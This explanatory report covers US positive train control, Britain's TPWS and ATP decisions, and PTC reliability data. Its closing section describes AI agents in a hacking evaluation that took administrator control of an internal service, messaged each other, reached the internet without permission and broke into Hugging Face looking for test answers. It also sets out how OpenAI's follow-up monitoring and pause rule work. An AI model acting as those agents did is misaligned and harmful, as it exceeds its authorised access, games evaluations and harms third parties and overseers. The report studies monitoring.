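The freight railroads needed more than 20,000 new antenna poles, each 25 to 65 feet tall, spaced one to two miles apart beside their tracks. The FCC considered this a federal project under historic preservation law because the antennas would use frequencies it licensed. State preservation officials and Native American tribes therefore had a right to review the poles, including many outside tribal land.

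Construction stopped in May 2013. The usual review process was not designed for so many small structures. According to a news report on the website of BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, 22,000 antennas were awaiting review. The report suggested that neither lawmakers nor the FCC had realized until early that year that the tribes would need to review them.

The FCC (2014) announced a settlement the following May. It let the railroads immediately use nearly 11,000 poles they had already built, about a third of the total. In return, they agreed to pay $10 million into a fund for tribal and state preservation projects and to train their employees in the review requirements.

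For the remaining poles, the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a federal agency, approved a shorter procedure, which the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Announces Adoption of Program Comment* (2014) describes. The procedure covered poles up to 75 feet tall on land the railroads already used for their tracks, but applied on tribal land only if the tribe agreed. Most poles in freight yards or within 500 feet of certain existing structures needed no review.

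For the rest, a railroad submitted a map of a group of poles and nearby historic sites, and tribes and state officials had 30 days to respond. If the parties could not agree, they had 10 more business days to negotiate. Any of them could then ask the FCC to decide within another 10 business days, so a disputed case would normally take about two months.

Under the procedure, tribes could still ask to monitor construction where it might disturb an unknown site. Bambi Kraus, who led the national association of tribal preservation officers, welcomed the procedure as "the dawn of a new era" in how tribes and railroads dealt with each other, according to *Tribes take role in major railroad safety upgrades across nation* (2014).

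The railroads blamed this review for at least a year's delay, but most of that time went into designing a workable process after construction had stopped. If the railroads and the FCC had identified the requirement in 2009 or 2010, they could have settled the procedure while suppliers were still developing the equipment. That would not have finished the server or locomotive software any sooner, though, so the poles alone probably did not make the railroads miss the 2015 deadline.

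### Could large railroads shut out small ones?

The companies that set the I-ETMS standard also controlled many of the frequencies it used. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could let them keep out competitors, who already faced the expense of equipping locomotives. A consortium could charge a new railroad too much for its frequencies. A host railroad could upgrade its PTC system and force every tenant to pay for matching changes. If two neighboring networks had different systems, starting a service across both might be too expensive.

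The evidence on radio licenses mostly suggests the opposite. By 2023 PTC-220 had more than 50 active leases under a single license. The lessees included Amtrak, commuter railroads in Chicago and Boston, and smaller freight companies such as the Utah Railway and the Florida East Coast Railway. PTC-220 also transferred some of its spectrum to the Alaska Railroad, a nonmember, with the FCC's approval. These transactions show that outsiders could get spectrum, but not whether they paid a fair price or whether anyone gave up before signing.

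The evidence is stronger that smaller companies had to follow the large ones' decisions. In 2013, GAO described commuter railroads as captive in many respects to the pace of the freight railroads and Amtrak, whose systems they were using. Metrolink expected continuing costs for supplier licenses and for what Kerwin called "industry-pushed software upgrades".

Hosts also had power over the schedule. Federal rules gave some small tenants until the end of 2023 to equip their locomotives if they made no more than four trips a day without PTC on lines that required it. According to the FRA, their hosts told them to finish by the end of 2020 anyway. The hosts had a good safety reason, because an unequipped train on a PTC line endangers other trains, but their decision gave the companies least able to afford the equipment three fewer years to install it.

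## Britain's choice of a simpler system

In December 1988, a signaling failure caused a collision at Clapham Junction in London that killed 35 people. As Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004) recount in *Evaluating train protection systems*, the public inquiry led by Anthony Hidden called for Automatic Train Protection (ATP) on much of the British Rail network within five years, with priority for the busiest lines. Like PTC, ATP supervises a train's speed throughout the journey and brakes it if the driver is about to pass a red signal.

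ATP would not have prevented the Clapham collision, according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history on the British rail regulator's website. The signaling itself was at fault, and ATP relies on the signaling to determine where a train must stop. But Clapham and another fatal crash three months later, at Purley, led the industry and the government to consider ATP seriously.

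British drivers already had the Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounded a warning as the train approached a red signal and applied the brakes unless the driver canceled the warning. Once the driver canceled it, AWS gave no further protection. British Rail took from the 1950s to the 1980s to install even this simple system, according to Dyer's *The future for UK train protection systems*.

### £14 million per life

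British Rail tested ATP on two routes out of London, the Great Western and the Chiltern. In 1994 it estimated that equipping the whole network would cost about £759 million over 20 years, according to Hansard (1996), the record of parliamentary proceedings. StrategicRISK, a risk management magazine, reported that British Rail expected ATP to save about 50 lives. It compared the resulting cost per life with the amounts then considered reasonable to spend:

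- **ATP:** about £14 million
- **Other railway safety measures:** about £2 million
- **Road safety measures:** about £700,000

Such values come from what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. Per death prevented, ATP cost seven times the railway value and 20 times the road value. The American regulator later found a similarly poor return on PTC.

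In March 1995, the transport secretary accepted advice that the costs of ATP far outweighed its benefits. The advice came from British Rail, the national safety commission and Railtrack, the company that had taken over the track. According to Hansard (1995), the commission thought other safety investments would probably save more lives and give better value for money.

This calculation was weakest in its treatment of disasters. The deadliest ATP-preventable accident in British Rail's analysis killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. British Rail acknowledged in its report that a death toll ten times as high was easy to imagine, but found no ready way to include that possibility.

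Riddington and colleagues simulated 25 years of operation on the line between London's Paddington station and Didcot. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, drawing the number and severity of accidents at random so that some runs included a disaster. ATP's benefits exceeded its costs in more than half the runs.

Random simulation does not by itself raise the average benefit, so the more favorable result must come from different assumptions. The study allowed for disasters and argued for a value of life of around £3.3 million in 2000 prices. It also examined a busy line where two fatal crashes had since occurred, so its result does not show that ATP was worth installing everywhere. Even after the second crash, the transport safety professor Andrew Evans told BBC News (1999) that rejecting ATP for the whole network had been correct.

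### How the Train Protection and Warning System works

After rejecting ATP, the industry chose a cheaper overlay, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses two pairs of loops on the track to send radio signals to passing trains.

The first pair forms a speed trap some distance before the signal. If the signal is red, the first loop starts a timer on the train. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast, and TPWS applies the brakes. The other pair, at the signal, is a train stop, which makes TPWS brake any train that passes the signal at red, whatever its speed.

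A driver who keeps to the permitted speeds and stops before the signal should never trigger TPWS. Unlike PTC, TPWS does not have to track the train's position continuously or predict its stopping distance. Nor did it need to measure the distance a train had traveled, which had caused trouble for British Rail's ATP. It also used existing AWS equipment, which saved space and wiring on the train.

The disadvantage is that TPWS may brake too late. The distance between a red signal and the point where a train passing it could hit another train is called the overlap, and the standard overlap is 200 yards. Dyer reports that basic TPWS could stop a train within that distance from 74 mph, if the train slowed at 12 percent of the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a train needs about 508 yards to stop from 74 mph, so the brakes have to come on about 308 yards before the signal.

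If a faster train starts braking at the same place and at the same rate, its speed at the end of the overlap is

remaining speed = √(starting speed² − 74²), with speeds in mph

| Speed when TPWS applies the brakes | Speed at the end of the overlap |
|---|---|
| 74 mph | 0 mph |
| 90 mph | 51 mph |
| 100 mph | 67 mph |
| 125 mph | 101 mph |

If a train goes through the speed trap too slowly to trigger it and then passes the red signal, only the train stop acts. It can stop a train travelling at about 46 mph within 200 yards. These figures leave out the time the brakes take to reach full force, so an actual train would need somewhat more distance to stop.

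About a third of Britain's rail mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph, and many trains could not brake at the required rate. Some overlaps were shorter than 200 yards, though others were much longer.

TPWS covers about 40 percent of the main line network, mostly at high-risk places such as signals before junctions, according to *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) from RSSB, the rail industry's safety and standards board. Elsewhere, a train can still pass a red signal or take a curve too fast without any response from TPWS.

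TPWS is also not fail-safe, as the Office of Rail Regulation acknowledged in *Train protection and warning system (TPWS) Fitment at permanent speed restrictions* (2007). If the equipment breaks, it may fail to brake the train, and the driver may not know about the fault. The American train-stop orders of the 1920s had tried to rule out such failures.

### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997, a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and crashed, killing seven people. Its AWS was off because of a reported fault that nobody had repaired. The train also had ATP, which was not in use.

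According to Dyer, later inquiries found that ATP would have prevented the crash but TPWS would not. Great Western's trains had been having almost ten AWS faults a week, and it was not unusual for them to run with AWS off. The ATP trial had suffered from a lack of commitment and was nearly dropped. After the crash, the company began using ATP properly, though the system still had reliability problems.

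Southall is therefore good evidence both of what ATP could do and of how little it helps if a railroad does not keep it working. A national order for ATP would have had to cover maintenance and use as well as installation.

On October 5, 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, also on the line from Paddington, and hit an express head-on. The collision killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the rail regulator (ORR, 2021). This time TPWS would have prevented the collision.

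The government had signed regulations requiring TPWS that summer, so Ladbroke Grove did not cause the mandate. But the project was already late. According to Hansard (1997), the plan in March 1997 was to test TPWS that year and start installing it by early 1998. Trials did not begin until 1998. An earlier start might have put TPWS at the Ladbroke Grove signal before the crash.

### Installation by 2003

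The Railway Safety Regulations 1999 required ATP where it was "reasonably practicable" and TPWS otherwise. *Train accident at Winsford South Junction*, by the government safety agency HSE, gives the deadline as January 1, 2004. After Ladbroke Grove, Railtrack promised to finish installation in 2003, and Rail Engineer (2015) reports that it was complete that year.

Britain went from a legal requirement to a working national system in about four years, compared with 12 for PTC. But it took 15 years from Clapham. Dyer attributes part of the delay to the privatization of British Rail, during which the project lost much of its momentum. The system also became more complex and expensive before trials started.

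Railtrack had estimated that TPWS would prevent about 65 percent of the accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20 percent of ATP's cost. By 2001 the estimated cost of TPWS was more than £450 million, about 60 percent of British Rail's 1994 figure for ATP. The comparison is rough because prices had risen since 1994, and the cost of ATP might have grown too.

On these figures TPWS was no longer a bargain. If ATP would have saved 50 lives and TPWS could save 65 percent of them, its cost was

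£450 million ÷ (0.65 × 50) = about £14 million per life

That is about the same as the figure that had ruled out ATP. It probably makes TPWS look worse than it was, because British Rail made its estimate of 50 lives before the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes, which together killed 38 people. By then, though, the best argument for TPWS was that Britain could have it soon.

TPWS performed about as well as Railtrack had expected. RSSB credits it with a 60 percent reduction in the combined risk from trains passing red signals, speeding and hitting the buffers at the end of a track. The industry had been more optimistic in Hansard (2002), estimating that TPWS would remove more than 80 percent of the risk that ATP could prevent.

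The number of trains passing red signals is a less reliable measure. It fell from 771 in 1994–95 to 596 in 1999–2000, before most of the TPWS equipment was in place, and to 288 in 2023–24. Better driving and other safety measures could explain part of the decline. In addition, TPWS often stops a train after it has passed the signal, which still adds to the count.

### The joint inquiry

Because both crashes involved red signals, the government asked Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, who led the crash inquiries, to consider train protection together. In their report, published in March 2001, they had to decide whether Britain should continue with TPWS while waiting for a more complete system.

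That system was the European Train Control System (ETCS), a form of ATP designed to work across national borders. European law would eventually require it on many British lines. More advanced forms of ETCS send movement authorities to the train by radio and can replace trackside signals. Neither British Rail's ATP nor TPWS met the European requirements, so the inquiry recommended against any major extension of the older ATP.

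Opponents of TPWS wanted to cancel it and install ETCS sooner. They argued that railroads would spend hundreds of millions of pounds on a system that used AWS components of doubtful reliability and would still allow some serious crashes. The track loops would be useless once ETCS arrived.

Passenger groups also worried that once companies had paid for TPWS, they would have less reason to replace it early. The cheapest course would be to wait until signals and trains wore out, which could delay ETCS for another 30 years.

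Supporters replied that ETCS was not ready and that drivers would meanwhile have only AWS on most lines. The inquiry agreed that canceling TPWS would not bring ETCS any sooner. It had considerable doubts about how well TPWS would work, but expected it to make deaths from trains passing red signals about two-thirds less likely.

The inquiry took the fear of delay seriously and proposed legal deadlines for ETCS:

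- **2006:** the East Coast and Great Western main lines;
- **2008:** every line with trains running above 100 mph;
- **2010:** every train running above 100 mph.

Uff and Cullen accepted that any complete system would cost many times what a cost-benefit calculation could justify. But they thought the decision should not rest on such calculations alone, because the public regards major rail disasters as intolerable. They also doubted that the industry, which privatization had divided among many companies, would install ETCS promptly without regulation.

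### Why the complete system came later

A year later, an industry report opposed this timetable. According to Riddington and colleagues, it argued that only Level 2, the radio-based form of ETCS, suited the whole British network, because Level 1 would limit capacity. Level 2 would not be available before 2008. The report also predicted that faster installation would cause deaths by pushing passengers onto the roads.

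It put the cost of the faster program at £75 million per life saved, partly because TPWS would already have prevented many of the deaths. The earlier ATP estimate shows how strong this effect can be. If TPWS prevents 65 percent of the deaths that ATP could prevent, ATP can save only the remaining 35 percent:

£14 million ÷ 0.35 = £40 million per life

The complete system costs nearly three times as much per life as before, although its price has not changed.

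The government accepted the argument against the inquiry's timetable. In January 2003, the safety agency released three reviews of the industry's plans. Railway Gazette (2003) reported that two of them condemned the inquiry's proposals as impractical and unjustified on safety grounds.

The critics of TPWS were right that it would weaken the case for ETCS. British law generally requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so reducing the risk also reduces what the law requires a company to spend. In 2021, ORR said TPWS had worked so well that installing ETCS purely for train protection was not reasonably practicable.

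It is less clear that Britain would have had ETCS much sooner without TPWS. The government rejected nationwide ATP in 1995, before TPWS was in place to reduce its benefits. Level 2 would not be ready before 2008, so canceling TPWS would have left most lines with only AWS for at least five more years. The inquiry planned to have both, with TPWS reducing the risk immediately and a legal deadline preventing it from becoming permanent. Britain installed TPWS but did not adopt the deadline.

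ETCS has spread slowly since then. The Thameslink route through central London has used it with automatic driving since 2018. In 2024, RSSB described the existing installations of ETCS and other ATP systems as "limited in scale". The plan for the rest of the network would take at least 30 years and was not fully funded. RSSB thought complete coverage was more than a generation away and might not be justifiable everywhere.

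As of June 2026, the regulator's history still described ATP on all main line routes as a plan. TPWS was supposed to be temporary, lasting until 2009 at the latest, but the regulator expected it to remain in use for many more years.

The passenger groups were also right to worry about replacement cycles. Most signaling equipment lasts 30 to 40 years, and the plan is largely to install ETCS when that equipment is replaced. RSSB warned that installing an older type of protection equipment when a line is renewed could postpone ETCS there for a similar period.

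Waiting has caused problems on the trial lines too. According to the consultants Sotera Risk Solutions, Chiltern's ATP is obsolete after nearly 30 years, and nobody makes the equipment any more.

RSSB now recommends improving protection against speeding while the network waits for ETCS. To avoid delaying ETCS further, it wants railroads to leave existing ETCS budgets alone unless there is strong evidence that spending the money elsewhere would improve safety.

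## Positive train control in service since 2020

After TPWS had been in use for about 20 years, Britain's rail industry was able to estimate how much it had reduced risk. PTC has covered all the American lines that require it only since December 2020, and there is less evidence of what it has achieved. Railroads' regular reports to the Federal Railroad Administration used to cover only failures. In 2021 the agency began asking about PTC's safety benefits as well.

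Railroads now file reports on positive train control (PTC) performance every three months. The reports list failures by the part at fault and count the enforcements in which it is "reasonable to assume" that PTC prevented an accident, according to the Federal Register's *Quarterly Reports of Positive Train Control System Performance* (2024). In September 2024 the FRA decided to keep the quarterly schedule because it helped the agency notice unreliable equipment and choose where to inspect. The agency did not publish a national total of prevented accidents with that decision.

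### Counting accidents that did not happen

Even a complete total would be hard to interpret. When PTC stops a train before a red signal, nobody can know whether the engineer would have braked a few seconds later. Of the 820 times trains ran past a signal on four large freight railroads in 2007 and 2008, only 12 led to accidents. At that rate, PTC has to prevent about 68 overruns to prevent one accident. Railroads have to judge each case themselves, and two companies could reasonably count the same stop differently.

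Another approach is to compare accidents before and after PTC. The NTSB investigated 22 preventable accidents in the decade after the 2008 law, or about 2.2 a year. If the risk had not changed, about one year in nine would still pass without an accident by chance, so a single accident-free year is weak evidence that the risk fell. Five in a row would be strong evidence, because at the old rate that would happen in only about one in 60,000 five-year periods.

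That comparison needs an equally careful count for the years since 2020. GAO's *Commuter Rail* (2024) still used the NTSB's older figure to illustrate PTC's benefits.

For now, individual cases are easier to interpret than the national record. In 2023, a BNSF train passed a stop signal and hit another train in British Columbia. It had PTC protection until it crossed the border. PTC is designed to prevent this kind of error, but one case cannot show how often it does.

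### Trains that could not start PTC

In 2023, PTC failed to start on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's 2024 proposal for new rules on outages. These counts of initialization failures exclude cases in which PTC started on another attempt in the same place, or before the train reached track that required it.

The figures also leave out faults in the equipment on the locomotive, so the total number of trains that could not start PTC was higher. The FRA counted only faults elsewhere, such as in the back office, the trackside units or the communications network, because it was considering how to handle failures that affect many trains at once.

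The agency also knew of eight system-wide outages that year, but there may have been more because reporting was voluntary. It expected about 1,100 initialization failures of the same kind in each future year, roughly as many as in 2023.

### What PTC problems cost in delay

*Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* (Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider range of problems, including faults on locomotives. The FRA published the study in July 2026, but the data run only from January 2018 to October 2020, a period when railroads were still finishing PTC. Seven railroads supplied data, and four had records complete enough to use.

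The records came mostly from help desks, whose staff open a ticket when PTC causes trouble. The researchers sorted the tickets by type of event and by cause, and calculated how long trains ran on average between events of each type. They entered those figures into a rail traffic model that estimated the delay to the affected train and to others on the line. The model covered 84 combinations of track layout and traffic level. To check the model, the researchers ran six kinds of failure through a simulator that railroads already used, and corrected the model until the two gave similar results.

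| Railroad | Hours of delay per 100,000 train-miles | Share of time PTC was active | Unneeded stops per million train-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 99.48% | 329 |
| B | 33.0 | 99.75% | 464 |
| C | 7.3 | 99.87% | 139 |
| D | 6.2 | 99.89% | 126 |
| All four, weighted by traffic | 8.2 | 99.79% | 183 |

Problems with positive train control (PTC) reduced the average train's speed by 0.05 mph, or 0.2 percent. Trains ran without active PTC for about one hour in every 480, or 0.2 percent of the time, down from 4.77 percent in an earlier phase of the research.

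PTC has done less well on unneeded stops. The four railroads averaged one every 5,500 train-miles, while an older goal had been no more than one false brake application per million train-miles. The new count is broader because it includes trains that had to stop when, for example, a trackside unit stopped communicating, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

Railroad B had by far the most delay. Its trains made shorter trips, so they had to start PTC more often for the same distance, and each start carried a chance of a mistake. It also had an unusual number of equipment faults and crew errors during the study, and it was already fixing some of the equipment.

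Across the four railroads, human errors in using PTC caused the most delay. Locomotive software faults caused the second most delay and the most unneeded stops, but crews could usually recover from them quickly. Locomotive hardware faults caused the most delay at terminals, where replacing a lead locomotive took 90 minutes in the model. They also caused the most running without protection, because crews usually could not repair the hardware during a trip.

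The researchers then tested what improvements would achieve.

| Improvement | Reduction in delay | Reduction in time without PTC |
|---|---|---|
| Human errors 2.5 times rarer | 19% | Almost none |
| Human errors 5 times rarer | 25% | Almost none |
| Locomotive hardware faults 2.5 times rarer | 10% | 45% |
| Locomotive hardware faults 5 times rarer | 14% | 60% |
| Replacing a locomotive in 30 minutes instead of 90 | 7% | None |

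They did not test halving the number of errors, but their results allow an estimate. Making human errors 2.5 times rarer removes 60 percent of them, and it saved 1.51 hours of delay per 100,000 train-miles. If delay is proportional to the number of errors, halving them would save

(1.51 ÷ 0.6) × 0.5 = about 1.26 hours

That is about 16 percent of all PTC delay. By the same method, halving locomotive hardware faults would reduce delay by about 8 percent and time without PTC by about 38 percent.

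A railroad that wants its trains to run on time should therefore begin with training and easier controls, which the researchers recommended as the first priority for efficiency. If keeping trains protected matters more, it should begin with the locomotive hardware. The researchers expected hardware faults to become more common as the equipment aged and recommended using data from the equipment to predict failures.

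These estimates depend on inconsistent records. Help desk staff often described problems in their own words, and railroads defined events differently. In early 2020, more than 30 percent of Railroad A's events had no known cause. The researchers concluded that their recommendations were not yet reliable enough to serve as a complete plan. The study also covers only reported events, so it would miss the time engineers lose by braking early to avoid an automatic stop.

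Software faults on locomotives became steadily rarer during 2020, so human error and hardware faults may now account for a larger share of the delay.

### Running trains when PTC is down

When PTC stops working, regulators have to decide whether trains should stop too. Stopping them strands passengers and halts freight, but letting them run leaves them without the protection that Congress required and gives the railroad less reason to hurry with the repair.

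Under the current rules, what happens when PTC fails depends on whether the train has already left. If PTC fails during a trip, the train may continue at a reduced speed. The eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, the government's online text of the rule, sets a limit of 40 mph on lines without block signals, or 30 mph if the train is carrying chemicals that are poisonous to inhale. It sets separate limits for lines with block signals. Where cab signals and automatic train control still work, a train may run at up to 79 mph. If the fault is on the locomotive, the train may go no farther than the next place the railroad has designated for repairs.

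Lower speeds reduce the danger but do not replace PTC. A passenger train traveling at 59 mph instead of 79 has 44 percent less energy in a collision, and the engineer has more time to react. But if the engineer misses a red signal on a line with no other automatic protection, no system will stop the train.

If PTC fails on a train before departure, the train generally may not run on a line that requires PTC. This makes sense for one faulty locomotive, because staff can repair or replace it at the terminal, whereas a train stopped on a main line blocks the trains behind it. But if a server failure prevents every train from starting PTC, the same rule can shut down a whole railroad.

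Until the end of 2022, a temporary exception let trains leave anyway under speed limits. The FRA had expected railroads to have problems at first and to solve them with experience. In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed a permanent exception that would become stricter with time:

- **For the first 24 hours:** trains could run under the same limits as when PTC fails during a trip.
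- **After 24 hours:** trains could not exceed restricted speed, which is at most 20 mph.

The exception would apply only when a failure affected several trains, and the FRA could deny it to a railroad whose outages kept recurring.

At 20 mph, a 40-mile commuter trip takes at least two hours, compared with about 40 minutes at a steady 59 mph. The second stage would nearly close a commuter line, which gives the railroad a strong reason to fix PTC within a day. That seems achievable, since two commuter railroads told the FRA that their recent outages had lasted about two hours. The first stage would let a railroad that lost PTC at midday take its passengers home that evening and warn them about the next day's service.

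Railroads strongly supported the plan. Labor unions agreed with the aim of keeping trains moving but worried that flexibility would weaken safety or delay repairs. The 24-hour limit addresses a single long delay well but does less about frequent short outages. Controlling those would depend on the FRA's willingness to deny the exception.

The agency valued this exception at only about $434,000 a year, based on an average passenger fare of $11 and a cost of $250 per freight train. The estimate probably understates the benefit, because a fare is a poor measure of how much being stranded harms a passenger.

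The proposal also covered planned outages, in which a railroad turns PTC off for maintenance or construction. Railroads already needed the FRA's approval for these, and the agency expected about 15 requests a year. Under the proposal, railroads would also have to show that each outage was as short as possible and happened when the risk was lowest.

The FRA knew of no accidents connected with such outages from 2022 to early 2024. It estimated that about 5,200 trains a year would run during them. The lack of accidents is reassuring, but so few trains provide little evidence of how much PTC reduces the risk.

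As of July 8, 2026, the rule did not include the 2024 proposal and still contained the text of the exception that expired in 2022. In the meantime, a railroad that loses PTC across its network must ask permission to keep running.

On Friday, December 5, 2025, the back office servers failed at two connected Florida railroads, Brightline, which runs intercity passenger trains, and the Florida East Coast Railway, a freight company. The outage also affected a third company that runs trains on the freight railroad's track. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests to Operate* (2025), both railroads applied for and received permission that day to run without positive train control until just before midnight on Monday, December 8, under speed limits and other restrictions.

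The FRA normally has 45 days to decide on such a request and invites public comments for 20 of them. Here it used an emergency provision and asked for comments afterward, in a notice that appeared on December 11, three days after the permission had ended.

The Florida case shows that individual approval can be fast enough when the regulator responds immediately. But while a railroad waits, it doesn't know whether it can run or under what conditions. The 2024 proposal would have let both railroads continue without waiting for an answer. It might also have been stricter, because the permission lasted more than three days and the proposal would have required restricted speed after one day.

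### When crews rely on the speed limit

PTC can also affect safety by changing how crews drive. In September 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration warned in *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* that some crews were depending on PTC where it gives only partial protection.

A train at restricted speed must be able to stop within half the distance the crew can see, so the safe speed changes with fog, darkness, curves and the weight of the train. PTC generally enforces only the 20 mph upper limit and does not detect a train standing on the track ahead, so a crew can stay within the limit and still be going much too fast.

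In the agency's example, a crew that can see 20 car lengths of clear track must be able to stop within 10, or 600 feet if each car is 60 feet long. The typical freight train in the earlier braking example would need about 1,300 feet to stop from 20 mph, so its engineer would have to slow to about 12 mph, even though PTC would allow the train to continue at 20.

The advisory lists seven recent collisions in which crews appear to have broken the rules on restricted speed or related signals.

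| Date | Speed at collision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 22, 2024 | 12 mph | A freight train hit a helper train, with no derailment |
| March 2, 2024 | 13 mph | A train hit a standing train, and a third train hit the derailed cars |
| December 6, 2024 | 20 mph | 18 freight cars derailed |
| December 23, 2024 | 30 mph | 4 locomotives and 4 freight cars derailed |
| December 19, 2025 | 17 mph | Passenger equipment derailed, injuring passengers and crew |
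| January 30, 2026 | 27 mph | A moving train hit a standing train |
| May 18, 2026 | 13 mph | 6 freight cars derailed |

In five of the seven collisions, the train was moving at 20 mph or less, which PTC's upper limit would allow, so these cases fit the agency's explanation well. The collisions at 27 and 30 mph do not fit it, because a working PTC system enforcing a 20 mph limit should have slowed those trains. The FRA did not explain why they were not slowed.

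The agency's findings were preliminary, and it blamed a combination of causes, including distraction and failure to slow down in poor visibility. It did not compare the number of these collisions with the number before PTC. The list is good evidence that PTC leaves a serious gap at low speeds, but not that PTC has made crews more careless.

The agency also blamed the way railroads check their crews. Its review of test records suggested that railroads were not doing enough to test whether crews on PTC lines could stop within half the distance they could see. A test that only checks whether a train stays under 20 mph would not show this. The FRA recommended more tests of trains following others onto occupied track, with reviews of onboard video and recorded data where possible. It also asked railroads to teach crews how weather, curves and train weight affect stopping distance.

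### What crews reported

An earlier study for NASA, which runs a confidential reporting system for railroad employees, looked at other difficulties in working with PTC. For *Positive Train Control (PTC) Study*, Hooey, Marfise and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people who had reported close calls caused mainly by PTC. They asked up to 45 questions, including whether employees relied on PTC to handle their trains and how long they needed to readjust when it failed.

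The researchers identified four subjects for the FRA and railroads to investigate further:

- differences between the restrictions in PTC and those in the crew's paperwork;
- training;
- employees' acceptance of PTC;
- the display and its alerts.

Crews have a separate written record of temporary speed limits. If PTC shows a different limit, the engineer has to work out which one is correct while driving the train.

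Everyone interviewed had volunteered and had already reported a problem with PTC, so the study can identify difficulties that occur but not how common they are among all crews.

Some crews may also try to avoid PTC braking. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Interface Design Issue* (2021) warned about locomotive brake controls after three tests between May and July of that year. In one, an engineer avoided automatic braking for speeding while an agency specialist watched. The tests found the weakness on both freight and passenger trains and in two PTC systems. The agency believed it mostly affected older locomotives with mechanical brake controls. The warning did not report how often crews had avoided braking this way in regular service.

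### Yearly running costs

Railroads also have to pay to keep PTC working after they install it. GAO surveyed the 29 public commuter railroads that had to install PTC, and 17 gave complete cost estimates for fiscal year 2022, with a median of about $2.4 million. PTC typically made up about 4 percent of a railroad's operating costs, but the share ranged from below 1 percent to 12 percent.

These figures are rough because most commuter railroads use PTC as an overlay on older signals. The same employees and contractors may maintain both, and many railroads do not record the work separately. One railroad told GAO that adding more detailed job codes in the past had led employees to use them less accurately.

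Larger railroads generally spent more in total but less per mile. In GAO's sample, a railroad with 10 percent more miles of PTC spent about 6 percent more on average. The sample was small and not representative, but the pattern makes sense, since even a short line needs servers and people who understand them.

Of the 17 railroads that gave complete projections, 15 expected their costs to rise between 2023 and 2025. The median increase was about 14 percent, and the largest was 112 percent. Many railroads found it hard to plan because they depended on a single supplier for some components. Of the 25 that answered the question, 18 said future costs were very or extremely difficult to predict because the supplier could raise its prices unexpectedly. Sixteen had similar trouble predicting when they would need to replace or upgrade software and equipment.

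Federal money is also harder to get for running PTC than for installing it. In 2019, before pandemic aid changed the pattern, the federal government provided an average of 37 percent of commuter railroads' capital funding but only 10 percent of their operating funding. State and local governments and passengers paid most of the remaining operating costs.

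## How AI companies monitor and stop their own agents

PTC now covers every rail line where it is required, but AI companies are still extending their monitoring to all the internal agents that write code, run experiments and take tests. In research, these agents often run without the safeguards that the companies build into their products.

Little is public about how AI companies monitor their own agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, found only two companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), that had published information about how they review their agents' work afterward.

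### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. The agents inferred that the answers might be among the data developers share on Hugging Face, and went looking for them.

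OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several alerts.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test were scanning the internal network | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, which then crashed | Took the service offline, fixed the flaws they had found, and resumed testing on July 7 |
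| July 19 | Agents were acting unusually inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, and the next day linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach |

The breach happened between the second and third alerts. OpenAI's agents reached the internet on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

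An OpenAI team had also noticed around late May that agents were leaving one another messages in the internal service and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand why those messages mattered.

People had warnings two weeks before the breach and did not act on them firmly enough. Stopping the June test alone probably would not have prevented the breach, because the agents later used a different security flaw. Staff shut down the compromised service on July 5, but agents found another way out about a day after testing resumed. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests off until it understood what the agents were doing.

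### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI already monitored some agents' written reasoning before the incident, mainly those that wrote code for its staff and some large training runs. It did not monitor every test in which a model could use tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company introduced afterward. Classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool calls and the order of its actions for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat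 safeguards.

OpenAI's monitor responds after an agent has acted. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something concerning. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. They can end the experiment immediately or take up to 30 minutes to check for a false alarm before they must pause it.

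The rule's main improvement is that staff now need good evidence that an alarm is false before letting the agent continue, so they must stop it when they are unsure. In June, they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages do not answer within a short time. This is a step toward fully automatic shutdown, which Axios reported as the company's goal.

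OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents reached the internet more than three days before they first took confidential data from Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what behavior to look for, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack. A page would also have helped only if staff had responded more cautiously than they did in June.

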